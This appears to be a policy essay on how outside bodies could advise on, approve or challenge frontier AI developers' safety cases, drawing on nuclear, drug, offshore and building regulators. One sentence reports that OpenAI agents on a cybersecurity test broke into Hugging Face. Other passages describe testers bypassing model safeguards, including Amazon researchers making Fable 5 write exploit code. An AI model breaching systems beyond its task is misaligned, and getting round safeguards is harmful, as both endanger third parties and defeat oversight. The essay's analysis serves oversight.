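AISI also advises ministers. In November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI at the same hearing. The government also published the letter, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.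 The advice reached the person with the power to act, but neither report establishes that it led to the new committee.

### Publishing the advice

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts on nuclear safety, at first advised in private. In June 1956 it examined plans for the Enrico Fermi reactor, an experimental reactor to be built on the shore of Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commission withheld the report and granted a construction permit two months later.

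Members of Congress were angry when they learned that the commission had withheld the report. In 1957 Congress established the committee by law, required it to review every application to build or run a power reactor, and required its reports to be public. The Fermi reactor was built anyway. Part of its fuel melted in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, but nobody was hurt. The committee had not predicted that fault, so the accident is poor evidence that its advice was right. The secrecy is a stronger ground for complaint, because the public could not judge the commission's decision without knowing what its own experts thought.

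The committee still cannot stop a licence, but it has changed what regulators require. In 1966 its members warned that a molten core might break through the containment building around a large reactor. The commission set up a task force on the problem and later required better emergency cooling. Today the committee writes to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff normally reply in writing, and the letters and replies are public.

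AISI publishes some of its findings too. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, although finding a universal jailbreak now took several hours rather than minutes. AISI avoided presenting the report as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Ministers use this kind of evidence. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament of AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But readers cannot learn from an industry-wide trend whether a particular company fixed a particular fault.

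METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more useful for that purpose, though Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of them. A body that needs its client's permission to publish should expect to be refused it when its findings are most damaging.

### The duty to accept or explain

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the sites where the US Department of Energy builds, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons. Congress created it in 1988, after years of safety problems at those sites. The department owns the sites and largely regulates its own nuclear safety there, much like an AI company that decides whether its own model is safe enough. The board cannot order the department to do anything, but it can make a formal recommendation, which starts a procedure set out in law.

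The board sends the Energy Secretary a draft recommendation for comment, then publishes the final version. The Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer with reasons for any rejection. The board can reaffirm a rejected recommendation, and the Secretary must then reconsider it, make a final decision and explain that decision to Congress. If the Secretary accepts, the department must produce a plan to carry out the recommendation. When the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, its recommendation also goes to the President.

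Secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, perhaps partly because refusing means defending the decision in public. But they sometimes refuse. In 2019 the board recommended better protection for workers at the tritium facilities at Savannah River in South Carolina, where an accident could release radioactive gas. The department rejected the recommendation, saying it was already making improvements. The board disagreed and reaffirmed its advice but could not compel the department to follow it.

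A high acceptance rate can make such a body look more effective than it is. The department can accept a recommendation and take years to carry it out, and the board may avoid recommending measures it expects the Secretary to refuse. Anyone copying the procedure should therefore require progress reports on accepted advice.

The deadlines would also need to change for AI. OpenAI and AISI went through many rounds of attack and repair in three months, and a reply 45 days after a model's release would be too late to affect that release. A developer could promise to answer each recommendation before release. If it needed to act sooner in an emergency, it could publish its reasons at the time.

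### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides the best statistical record of whether a decision-maker follows advice. It decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices, and it often consults committees of outside experts first. The committees usually meet in public and vote on questions the agency sets, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency does not have to follow the vote.

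*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the committees' votes with the agency's decisions from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from its committees' advice 22 per cent of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive, for example by refusing a product that the committee had supported.

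*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only drugs, from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 committee votes, or 88 per cent. Among drugs seeking their first approval, the agency approved 97 per cent of those a committee supported, but withheld approval from only 67 per cent of those a committee opposed. In this sample, when the FDA overruled its advisers, it was usually more permissive than they were.

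The two studies therefore reach opposite results on what happens when the agency and its advisers disagree. They cover different products and years, and the result also depends on how long researchers follow each application. If the FDA turns down a drug that its committee supported and approves it two years later, a short study will record a disagreement and a longer one may record agreement. After negative votes, the FDA still approved the product about one time in three. This finding matters more for a safety reviewer, whose hardest task is to persuade a decision-maker to stop.

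Neither study can directly measure how much the committees influence the FDA. The agency might have reached the same decision without a committee. Its staff also write the briefing papers and choose the questions, so they can influence the vote as well as respond to it. The agency also chooses which drugs to send to a committee, and these tend to be the difficult ones.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how a public disagreement can play out. In November 2020, no member of the FDA's committee voted that the evidence was enough to show the drug worked. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it reduced a brain protein that might be linked to the disease. Three of the advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024. The committee did not stop the approval, but its public vote gave doctors, insurers and journalists a reason to examine the decision closely.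 Aaron Kesselheim, one of the advisers who resigned, also co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, but anyone can check the study's count against public records.

### Reasons to start with advice

A developer may be more candid with a body that cannot punish it. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring systems. Anthropic shared its documented vulnerabilities and the live scores from its classifiers. This access, which real attackers would not have had, helped the testers find faults faster. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues on similar grounds that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The argument is plausible but hard to test. Companies show early drafts even to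 nuclear regulators that can refuse them a licence, so a reviewer's power does not always prevent candour.

Advice can also be quick. CAISI, which has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. An adviser can report a fault as soon as it finds one, without first deciding whether the whole system is acceptable or preparing for an appeal. It can also start work before the developer has finished the safeguards, when changes are easiest to make.

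Buhl and colleagues suggest that a government could require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator any power to penalise them or restrict release. This would let a new regulator practise reviewing the cases, and the government would add powers only if evidence emerged that future models posed serious risks. Buhl and colleagues warn that decision-makers should not rely too heavily on the reviewers until they have built up enough skill.

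Under this plan, advisers get little practice at deciding how good a safety case has to be. A new body could get some by privately recording, for every case it reviews, whether it would have approved the release. After a year or two, it could compare those decisions with what happened. The government should also set a date at the outset for deciding whether the body needs powers, since a provisional arrangement that suits both ministers and developers can easily become permanent.

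### Objections and replies

Developers can ignore advice. This is the central criticism of AISI made by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Its *Safety first?* (2024) argues that testing is meaningful only when the law also provides a power to block release. It compares AISI's position to testing drugs against standards set by the drug company, with no regulator able to refuse approval. The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic show that this claim is too strong, since testing without such a power did improve their safeguards. But neither company had to give up a launch to make those repairs. The FDA's record is a warning about advice that would require a large sacrifice from a developer, because even a public vote against a drug often failed to stop it.

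Publication, a duty to answer and the prospect of regulation all make advice harder to ignore. Narayan said in August 2026 that ministers would consider legislating if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. Such a threat works only while developers believe it, and it gives them a reason to cooperate just enough to avoid legislation.

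Developers can also withdraw access. Anthropic reportedly did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September 2026 release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), though by October AISI was testing other new models (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). If AISI tests a model only after launch, it can still find faults, but the developer can no longer fix them before anyone uses the model (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

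An adviser can have a legal right of access without the power to decide, but that right may not be enough to secure access. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has had such a right from the start, yet in 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that narrowed which facilities and information it would open to the board. Congress responded the following year by strengthening the board's right of access. The law helped because the board could appeal to a legislature that was prepared to defend it. A body that relies on a voluntary agreement can do little more than announce that it has been denied access.

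Finally, a developer can cite the review as an endorsement. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists AISI, CAISI and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. The list is accurate, but it doesn't include what the testers found. AISI's refusal to call any system safe gives some protection, but only to readers who know about it.

A better defence is for the body to publish a short summary of each review, covering what it examined, what it could not examine and which of its main objections remain. Its agreement with the developer can require the developer to link to that summary whenever it mentions the review publicly. If secrecy rules out a summary, the body should forbid the developer from mentioning the review in its publicity.

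### When advice is enough

The experience of the older bodies suggests that advice works best when the recipient answers to somebody with power. The reactor committee and the FDA's committees advise regulators that can refuse permission, and Congress backs the weapons board. AISI advises companies that make their own release decisions and a government that, as of late 2026, has no legal power to block a frontier model. The committees' record therefore probably overstates how far AI developers would follow similar advice.

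Advice alone is reasonable when a wrong decision would do limited harm or could be reversed, as when a developer runs a model on its own servers and can withdraw it. It is much less suitable when a developer plans to publish the weights of a dangerous model. An advisory body also needs access early enough to affect the decision, the right to publish without the developer's consent, and a named person at the developer who must reply. If it lacks any of these, its founders should not describe it as a safeguard on release, though it may still do useful research.

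Someone outside the reviewing body should regularly check whether its advice is having an effect. Each warning sign below can have an innocent explanation, so the table also lists what to look at before drawing a conclusion.

| Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| The recipient asks for advice less often | Whether it has fewer difficult decisions to make or is avoiding scrutiny. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021 |
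| Reviews arrive after the decision | Whether the developer supplied the material late or the body worked slowly |
| The same fault appears in successive safety cases | Whether the developer accepted the earlier finding, and what it did next |
| The recipient follows only cheap advice | How it responded each time the body recommended delaying or restricting a release |
| The developer almost never disagrees | Whether early drafts contained tougher findings that the body later dropped |

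The fourth row is the most informative, but a body that has never recommended a delay must leave it blank. Either every model it reviewed was ready for release, or it has learned not to recommend delays. Its unpublished drafts and its private record of which releases it would have approved should help to show which is true. If developers have repeatedly launched against serious objections without giving a convincing reason, better-written advice is unlikely to change their behaviour, and the government should consider giving a reviewer the power to stop a release. A committee of MPs reached a similar view in November 2026, when it proposed a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

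## The gatekeeping role: no release without approval

A gatekeeper, unlike an adviser, can make the developer wait. Whoever sets up such a body must decide which plans need approval, what happens when the body misses a deadline, which conditions it may attach and when an approval expires. British law settles these questions for offshore oil, nuclear power and tall buildings. The US government had not settled most of them when it held back two developers' frontier models in June 2026.

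### What triggers the gate

Buhl and colleagues intend safety cases to support decisions about development as well as deployment, so a reviewing body's approval could be required at several points in a model's life. Release is the easiest point to define, and it exposes the most people to the model. But requiring approval at release does not address harm that the model causes earlier, during training or internal use.

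This danger became real in July 2026 when, as METR later reported, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on the tasks a model attempts, so the model can pick up new abilities and bad habits during the run. OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into full safety cases, but doubts that cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

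OpenAI has since described gates of its own in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders can use it. For its flagship model, Astra, the company also required an alignment test before more employees could use the model. OpenAI runs these gates itself, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. The gates go further than the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. That framework covers released models and, for some risks only, models the company uses internally.

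Requiring approval before training is difficult in practice because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. At the start of a run, the developer can base its safety case only on earlier models and on how well it has isolated the training system. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring at this stage, and believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. A reviewing body could check the isolation before the run begins, approve training up to a set amount of computing power or test score, and ask for new evidence when the run reaches that limit.

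An approval should cover a particular combination of model, safeguards and users, because the same model can be released in different ways. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. If a developer removes a safeguard, admits many more users or publishes the weights after release, it should need a new approval even though the model is the same. Routine updates should not need one, or the body would soon have more cases than it could review.

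### What counts as approval

Under active approval, the developer waits until the body says yes. The alternative is approval by silence, in which the developer may go ahead if the body has not objected by a deadline. In the United States, for example, a company may normally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders it to hold off.

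Approving a case automatically when the regulator misses its deadline protects applicants from delays, but it also means that cases pass unread when staff fall behind. That may be tolerable for a small change to a model already in use. For a model whose release could cause mass casualties, a missed deadline should instead send the case to a named senior official, who must decide it and publicly explain the delay.

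A reviewing body can also approve a plan with conditions. For an AI model, it might limit the number of users, require certain safeguards or insist on further tests by a set date. British nuclear regulators did something similar with the EPR, the French reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point. In December 2011 they accepted the design provisionally and listed 31 issues that its designers still had to resolve, then accepted it fully a year later. The designers could plan around a known list, and nobody could run the reactor in the meantime. By contrast, a developer that releases a model on a promise to finish the tests later exposes the public to risks that the safety case has not yet addressed.

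Finally, approvals need to expire. A fixed date is simple to enforce but doesn't account for what happens before it. Expiry can also depend on events, such as a jump in the model's test scores or someone finding a way around its safeguards. The body should write these events into the approval, because once a model has millions of users, the developer has strong reasons to argue that any new problem is minor.

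### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and the fire burst pipelines that connected the platform to others nearby. The disaster killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the platform's inspections so superficial that they were of little use as a test of safety.

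The government accepted all 106 recommendations in Cullen's 1990 report. The most important was that the operator of every installation should write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Cullen also wanted a different regulator, because the Department of Energy was responsible for both promoting oil production and policing its safety. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety.

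The new regulations let North Sea installations keep operating while HSE reviewed their safety cases. Operators had submitted a case for every installation by November 1993, and HSE had accepted all of them by November 1995, so for up to two years platforms ran on cases that HSE had not yet accepted. A new AI regulator would face the same problem with models already in use, and could likewise set a fixed date after which no model may operate without an accepted case.

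A new production platform cannot start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must get the case accepted again before making a major change, and must thoroughly review all of it at least every five years.

Since Piper Alpha, Britain has had no offshore disaster on the same scale, and serious leaks of oil and gas have become much less common. This improvement can't be attributed entirely to the safety case rules, because operators also fitted better shutdown valves and tightened their control of maintenance work after the disaster. An accepted safety case also doesn't guarantee that a platform is well maintained. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations, all of which needed an accepted case to operate, and found widespread weaknesses in the upkeep of safety-critical equipment. A gatekeeper for AI would likewise have to check, after approval,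 that the developer still runs the safeguards it described.

### Hold points at nuclear sites

Anyone who wants to build or run a nuclear power station in Britain needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence's 36 standard conditions require the operator, among other things, to produce safety cases, sort proposed changes by how much they could affect safety, and divide construction and major changes into stages. ONR can then make any stage a hold point, which the operator may not pass without ONR's consent. At Hinkley Point, for example, EDF needed ONR's consent in 2018 before pouring the concrete base for the first reactor.

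Hold points let ONR concentrate on the steps that are hardest to undo. The operator handles lesser changes through its own procedures, which ONR inspects. A similar system for AI could have hold points before a large training run, wide internal use, public release and publication of the weights. The developer would decide everything in between.

The Hunterston B power station in Scotland shows how an approval can expire. Its reactor cores were made of graphite bricks, which crack with age, and too many cracks could in theory distort the channels for the control rods that shut the reactor down. EDF's safety case for Reactor 3 allowed for 350 cracks of the most worrying kind. In 2018, when the reactor was already shut down for inspection, EDF estimated that it had about 370.

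The reactor stayed off while EDF wrote a new safety case and ONR examined it. In August 2020, more than two years after the shutdown, ONR allowed a restart, but only for about six months of operation, after which EDF had to stop and inspect the core again. The limit of 350 cracks was the point at which the old safety case no longer applied, not the point of danger, since ONR later accepted a case that allowed for more cracks.

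AI developers have no measurement as good as a count of cracks, but they could still name the results that would end an approval, such as a hacking test score above the highest that the safety case considered. Nuclear regulators also have more time. A two-year pause would outlast the commercial life of most frontier models. In 2025 a government review led by the economist John Fingleton blamed overcautious regulation for some of the delay and cost of British nuclear projects.

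### The Building Safety Regulator

The Building Safety Regulator, the UK's newest gatekeeper, is the clearest example of the delay that gatekeeping can cause. Parliament created it for England after the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. Since October 2023, construction of a residential building at least 18 metres or seven storeys high cannot begin without the regulator's approval, known as gateway two. Major work on existing towers, including the removal of dangerous cladding, also needs approval.

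The regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks for a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one. In mid-2025, developers of new buildings were typically waiting around 36 weeks for approval, and the regulator said it was turning down about 70 per cent of applications. An application is not automatically approved if the regulator misses the deadline. The applicant can then ask the government to decide, but many agreed to give the regulator more time.

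The regulator complained that applications lacked basic information about fire safety or structure. Developers complained that they had little guidance on what a good application contained, that different teams asked for different things, and that they often waited months to hear about a missing document. Both complaints can be true, because the building rules mostly state what a building must achieve and leave the designer to show how. A safety case regime works the same way. An application can fail because the building is dangerous or because its paperwork is incomplete, so the rejection rate does not measure how many unsafe buildings the regulator stopped. Some of the delay made people less safe, because residents stayed longer in towers with dangerous cladding.

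In June 2025 the government announced new leaders, more than 100 extra staff and a faster process for the regulator. The regulator set up a team of in-house specialists for new buildings, sent batches of applications to engineering firms and made more use of conditional approval. The industry published guidance on what an application should contain. In January 2026 the government moved the regulator out of HSE and into a separate body under the housing ministry. The regulator has reported faster decisions since these changes, especially on new applications. Whoever sets up an AI gatekeeper should have the guidance and the specialists in place before approval becomes compulsory.

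### The United States in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government intervened three times in the release of frontier models, on very different legal footings.

| Date | What the government did | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Told agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme | An executive order that does not authorise compulsory licensing | Developers may choose whether to take part |
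| 12 June | Required a licence for foreign nationals to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law, on a disputed reading | Anthropic switched off both models for everyone until the controls eased |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | None; it was a request | About 20 companies had access at first, and the public launch followed in July |

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme for early government access to some AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. According to *Artificial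 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The order adds that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory system of licensing or advance clearance. The government would therefore get access for up to 30 days, but its silence at the end of that period would have no legal effect.

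Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, long before the scheme was due. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, and a legal restriction on foreigners' access became, in practice, a worldwide recall.

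The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other is a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

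Neither establishes that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but never obtains the weights or the source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, thought there was a plausible legal framework for such an order. He also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

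The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models on the market could do the same. But according to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the technique could help to make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

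On 26 June, according to Tech Policy Press, the government let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence, an improvised conditional approval. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the remaining controls that day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World.

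Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said officials were concerned because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the government requested the limited release and says such a process should not become the "long-term default".

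Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the customers' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 companies. More tests and meetings followed. A source then told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had a "green light" to launch, and the company set the public release for 9 July. A White House official denied that permission was "required or granted" and said the decision was entirely OpenAI's.

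That may be correct as a matter of law, but OpenAI had just seen the government force the models of a competitor, Anthropic, off the market. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, telling Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. OpenAI had been showing the government its plans since before the action against Anthropic, so fear was probably not its only reason for agreeing.

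### A gate without a published standard

Many critics accepted that the government might need to stop a dangerous release, but complained that nobody outside it could tell what a developer had to show. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in *What Should Be Done* that officials did not know which safeguards would satisfy them and would therefore refuse every request. He was wrong about the outcome, since GPT-5.6 went on general release within weeks. His point about the missing standard holds, because the next developer could not learn from the release what had persuaded the government. The essay carries a note that it does not give OpenAI's views, but Ball is not a neutral party on regulation.

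Without a standard, outsiders also could not judge the dispute over Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the Amazon technique minor, but it conceded that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious such a technique is. It proposed four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. A gatekeeper could use these criteria, but it should set the pass mark itself, because the companies drafting the criteria will have to meet it.

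The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as A&O Shearman noted. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that a system with no published criteria and no appeal would let the government favour some companies over others. This suspicion was hard to dispel in Anthropic's case because the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting.

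In the government's defence, the models arrived before the testing scheme was ready, and officials who believe they have found a serious danger cannot wait for a consultation. Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models to pass the test if they knew the questions. A body can keep its questions secret and still publish what it is testing for, what result is needed to pass and how to appeal. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

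### When a gate is worth its cost

A simple test can help to decide whether a gate is worthwhile. For each safety case, a gate pays if

q·d·H > (1 − q)·e·B + C

The left side is the harm that the gate prevents. Here q is the chance that a case is unsound, d is the share of unsound cases that the body catches, and H is the average harm from approving an unsound case. H is an average because most unsound cases will not end in disaster. If one in a hundred led to $1 trillion of damage and the rest to none, H would be $10 billion.

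The right side is the loss from requiring approval. Here e is the share of sound cases that the body refuses, B is the benefit lost with each such refusal, and C is the cost of review and delay for every case.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of safety cases are unsound and that releasing a system with an unsound case causes $10 billion of harm on average. The reviewing body catches half of the unsound cases but wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the sound ones, and each wrongful refusal loses $1 billion of benefit. Review and delay cost $30 million per case. Requiring approval then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $100 million of harm per case. Wrongful refusals cost 0.98 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $49 million per case, which brings the total cost to $79 million. The benefit exceeds the cost by $21 million per case, but modest changes to the numbers can reverse the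 result.

| Change to the invented numbers | Harm prevented per case | Cost per case | Does the gate pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $79m | Yes |
| The body catches 30% of unsound cases | $60m | $79m | No |
| The body wrongly refuses 10% of sound cases | $100m | $128m | No |
| Review and delay cost $60m | $100m | $109m | No |
| Average harm is $20bn | $200m | $79m | Yes |

With the other numbers unchanged, the body has to catch about 40 per cent of unsound cases to break even, so a gate run by weak reviewers can be worse than no gate, even when the danger is real. Under this test, gates are also easier to justify for the few decisions that could do enormous harm, because H varies far more between releases than the cost of a review does.

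Delay could easily be the largest cost. Ball points out that developers recover a significant part of their training costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. But only part of a company's lost sales is a loss to society, because many customers will use another model in the meantime. If that model is less safe, the delay also does some harm beyond the company's losses.

The test leaves out several considerations. A developer that knows it must pass a gate may write better cases and build safer systems, which lowers q before any review begins. It may also relax its own checks because it expects the body to catch mistakes, which raises q. A refusal is rarely final, so B should usually be the benefit lost while the developer repairs the case. The test also adds up monetary gains and losses regardless of who bears them, although the developer collects much of the benefit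 and other people bear most of the harm. Finally, it treats a 1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion, and few governments would agree.

Nobody knows q, d or H for frontier AI. The body can estimate d by slipping cases with deliberate faults into its workload and counting how many its reviewers find. A second team could help estimate e by rereading some of the refused cases. An advisory body would also catch some faults, so a government choosing between the two roles should count only the extra harm that the power to refuse would prevent.

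### Burden of proof and leverage

A safety case places the burden of proof on the developer. Requiring approval before release enforces that burden, because the model isn't released while the evidence is unclear. In the Fable dispute, the government intervened after the release, in a hurry and on contested evidence, and Anthropic could reasonably ask it for proof. If approval had been required, the company would have had to explain before the launch how much a successful attack on its safeguards could reveal.

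The same rule can be harsh on a developer with a safe model and a poor argument. A gatekeeper that applied it strictly would have rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, whose conclusion METR accepted only because of other evidence. The body should let the developer add the missing evidence and resubmit without going to the back of the queue.

A gatekeeper also has leverage, because the developer cannot proceed without supplying the test results it asks for. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to review "without consequence" much as the Ada Lovelace Institute does, and the events of June partly support them. With Fable off the market, Anthropic built and tested a new filter in less than three weeks. But a reviewing body can also use its leverage to demand the wrong thing. The June events do not settle whether the filter was worth the disruption,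 since Anthropic maintains that the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work.

### Delay, blurred responsibility and capture

The most common objection to gatekeeping is delay, and the Building Safety Regulator's record shows that the objection is serious, though much of the delay there was avoidable. A reviewing body can reject an incomplete case within days, discuss its main concerns with the developer before the formal submission, and require approval only for models above a stated level of danger. It can also publish its waiting times and its reasons for refusing cases. If it still falls behind, the government should give it more staff or fewer cases to review. Lowering the standard to clear the queue would remove most of the benefit of review while keeping the burden.

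Another objection is that approval blurs responsibility. A developer may treat acceptance as proof of safety and stop looking for problems, while the reviewing body may be slow to admit that it approved something dangerous. British offshore law addresses this by leaving responsibility with the operator, who remains liable if something goes wrong. When the regulator accepts a safety case, it agrees that the operator's approach could control the risks if carried out as described, but it does not certify the platform as safe.

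The American arrangement had no such clarity. Lutnick announced that the government had helped to "approve" Fable, while another official insisted that only companies decide on releases. If either model had then caused serious harm, the company could have cited the government's tests in its defence, and the government could have replied that the company had been free to choose. An approval should state in writing what the body examined, what it relied on the developer to do, and that the developer remains responsible for the system.

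Capture is harder to prevent, and the pressure can come from government as well as from developers. Cullen wanted offshore safety taken away from the department that promoted oil production, yet the Building Safety Regulator now sits under a ministry that wants 1.5 million new homes. A rising approval rate there could mean better applications, better guidance or a more lenient regulator, though the arrangement itself does not show that standards have slipped. An AI gatekeeper's approval rate would be just as hard to interpret if its government hoped to attract developers.

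Publishing decisions and letting both developers and the public appeal them help. If only developers can appeal, every challenge pushes the body towards approval. An outside team should also re-examine a random sample of accepted cases each year, because developers will complain about a wrongful refusal, but a wrongful approval may go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

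## The challenge role: objections the developer must answer

A body in the challenge role can only require the developer to answer each fault in writing before anyone decides whether to go ahead. It cannot refuse permission as a gatekeeper can, and that power causes much of the delay and lobbying around gatekeepers. The US Energy Secretary must similarly answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but the board mostly recommends what the department should do. A challenger questions particular steps in the developer's argument, so the developer has to defend its evidence as well as its plans.

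### The objections log

The body and the developer keep a shared log. For each defeater, or reason to doubt a claim in the safety case, the body records which claim it would undermine, why it might be true and what evidence would settle it. The developer must answer by an agreed date, and can fix the fault, rebut the defeater or concede it.

A named person then decides what happens to the doubt. They close it if the evidence shows that it is mistaken or that the developer has fixed the fault. They accept it as a remaining risk, and give their reasons, if it may be correct but the danger is tolerable. They leave it open if nobody knows enough to close or accept it.

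In the power-grid example, the developer claims that an amateur using its model could not break into the grid's computers. Part of the log might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Doubt | Claim it would break | Developer's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers gave the model poor tools | Low scores mean the model is weak at hacking | With better tools, the model solved 14 per cent of the exercises, up from 11. Apprentices solve 40 per cent | Closed. Reopen if any later score exceeds 25 per cent |
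| An attacker could spread the work over many accounts | The monitoring software would notice an attack | The company tried this, and the software caught 9 attempts out of 10 | Accepted as remaining risk for six months |
| The exercises use office computers, but grids also rely on specialised control equipment | The exercises resemble a real attack | Two experts think control equipment is harder to attack. The company has no test of it | Open. The company must build a test |

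The doubt about control equipment matters most. The experts' opinion, even if correct, doesn't establish what this model can do, so the named person can't honestly close the doubt. Whoever decides on the release then knows that the safety case depends on an untested assumption. They can wait for the test, restrict access to the model, or go ahead and defend that choice later.

The named person should be senior, should not have written the safety case and should not be paid according to the launch date. The challengers shouldn't take this job, because they would be judging their own objections. But they should be able to record their disagreement beside any decision.

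### Why authors need a challenger

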